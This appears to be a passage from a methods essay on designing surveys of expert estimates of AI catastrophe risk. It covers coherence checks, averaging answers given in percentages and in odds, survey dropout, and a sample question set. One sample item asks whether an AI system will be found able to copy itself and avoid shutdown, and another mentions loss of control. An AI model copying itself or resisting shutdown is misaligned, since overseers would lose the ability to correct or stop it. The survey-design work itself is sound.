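Coherence helped because it picked out people who knew the answer, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so coherence may help less there. Respondents can be perfectly coherent whether they give every pathway 0% or are certain of doom. Collins and colleagues also found that coherence on one set of questions was a poor guide to accuracy on others. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that researchers do not all agree that accurate judgments have to be coherent. It seems sensible to use incoherence to find answers that need a second look, but not to decide whose opinion counts.

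In the most recent test, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answer questions from a forecasting benchmark along with related ones, such as the opposite event or a broader version of the same event. Moving the forecasts to the nearest set of probabilities that didn't contradict each other improved their squared-error score by only 2.8%, while averaging ten separate attempts at each question improved it by 6.6%. Training a second model to read the reasoning behind each forecast and reconcile the forecasts improved the score by 9.3%. A model given the same job without that training removed every contradiction but made the forecasts 4% worse.

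If people are similar, a researcher will gain more by asking respondents why their answers conflict, or by asking them again, than by correcting their arithmetic.

### Averaging answers from different formats

Contradictory answers in two formats are harder to resolve. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. A researcher who wants a single number might be tempted to average the two.

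The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%. Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds instead, which for two answers is the square root of their odds multiplied together. The odds here are about 0.053 and 0.000000067, so the geometric mean is about 0.000059, or 1 in 17,000. The ordinary average is more than 400 times as large.

The lower answer has almost no effect on the ordinary average. If the graduates had said 1 in 15 billion instead of 1 in 15 million, the ordinary average would still be 2.5%, while the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 530,000. The ordinary average makes sense if each format is equally likely to give the right number. The geometric mean makes sense if one format makes people overstate the odds by about the same factor as the other makes them understate them. No evidence supports either assumption, so the researcher should report "5% in percentages,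 1 in 15 million in odds" without averaging them.

### The case for a short survey

Each extra question gives respondents another reason to stop. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and warn that longer surveys by email or online risk losing respondents. Karger and colleagues expected that writing good conditional questions would severely test forecasters' patience.

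DellaVigna and colleagues' survey gives an idea of how many responses may be lost. Each of the 106 people could predict the results of up to three experiments, and the researchers offered some of them a gift card, or a chance to win one, for completing all three. They completed 232 of a possible 318 sets of predictions, or 73%.

Dropout also matters because people who leave a survey may differ from those who stay. Suppose 200 people start a survey, and half would put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and half at 10%. If 60 people in the first half get bored and quit, the average rises from 5.5% to 7.4%, though nobody has changed their mind.

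Most of these steps may make answers more consistent without making them more accurate, and a long report full of adjusted figures may look more reliable than it is. A small survey can leave out the adjustments for that reason. The concern applies less to randomising the answer format, which adds no questions and deals with the largest known effect. DellaVigna and colleagues thought that 15 to 30 forecasters would be enough for studies like theirs. Estimates of AI catastrophe vary far more, so each version probably needs many more people.

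A researcher who wants to ask more questions can divide them among several groups, as Hemming and colleagues suggest, and make the bare question the only one that every group answers.

### A sample question set

In this example, an AI catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and that this would not have happened without AI. Respondents give 15 numbers for the first five items in one sitting and answer the sixth item a month later.

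1. How likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100? (Respondents fall at random into four groups, which answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without a list of reference events.)
2. How likely is it that, by the end of 2028, a single event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage? (This one can be scored.)
3. How likely is each of these by the end of 2100? Count each future once, under its main cause.
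   - An AI catastrophe happens through loss of control, through deliberate misuse, through an accident, or in any other way.
   - No AI catastrophe happens because nobody builds AI that is capable enough, because developers keep it under control, because governments or others contain the damage, or for any other reason.
4. How likely is it that, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group will find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown? If that happens, how likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100? If it doesn't, how likely is one? (The last two answers, weighted by the first, should average to the answer to item 1.)
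5. Please read this one-page scenario. How likely is a catastrophe that follows roughly this course, and how likely is an AI catastrophe of any kind by the end of 2100? (A random quarter of respondents read the scenario before item 1.)
6. What are the lowest and highest plausible probabilities of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100, and what is your best guess? If your best guess has changed since last month, why?
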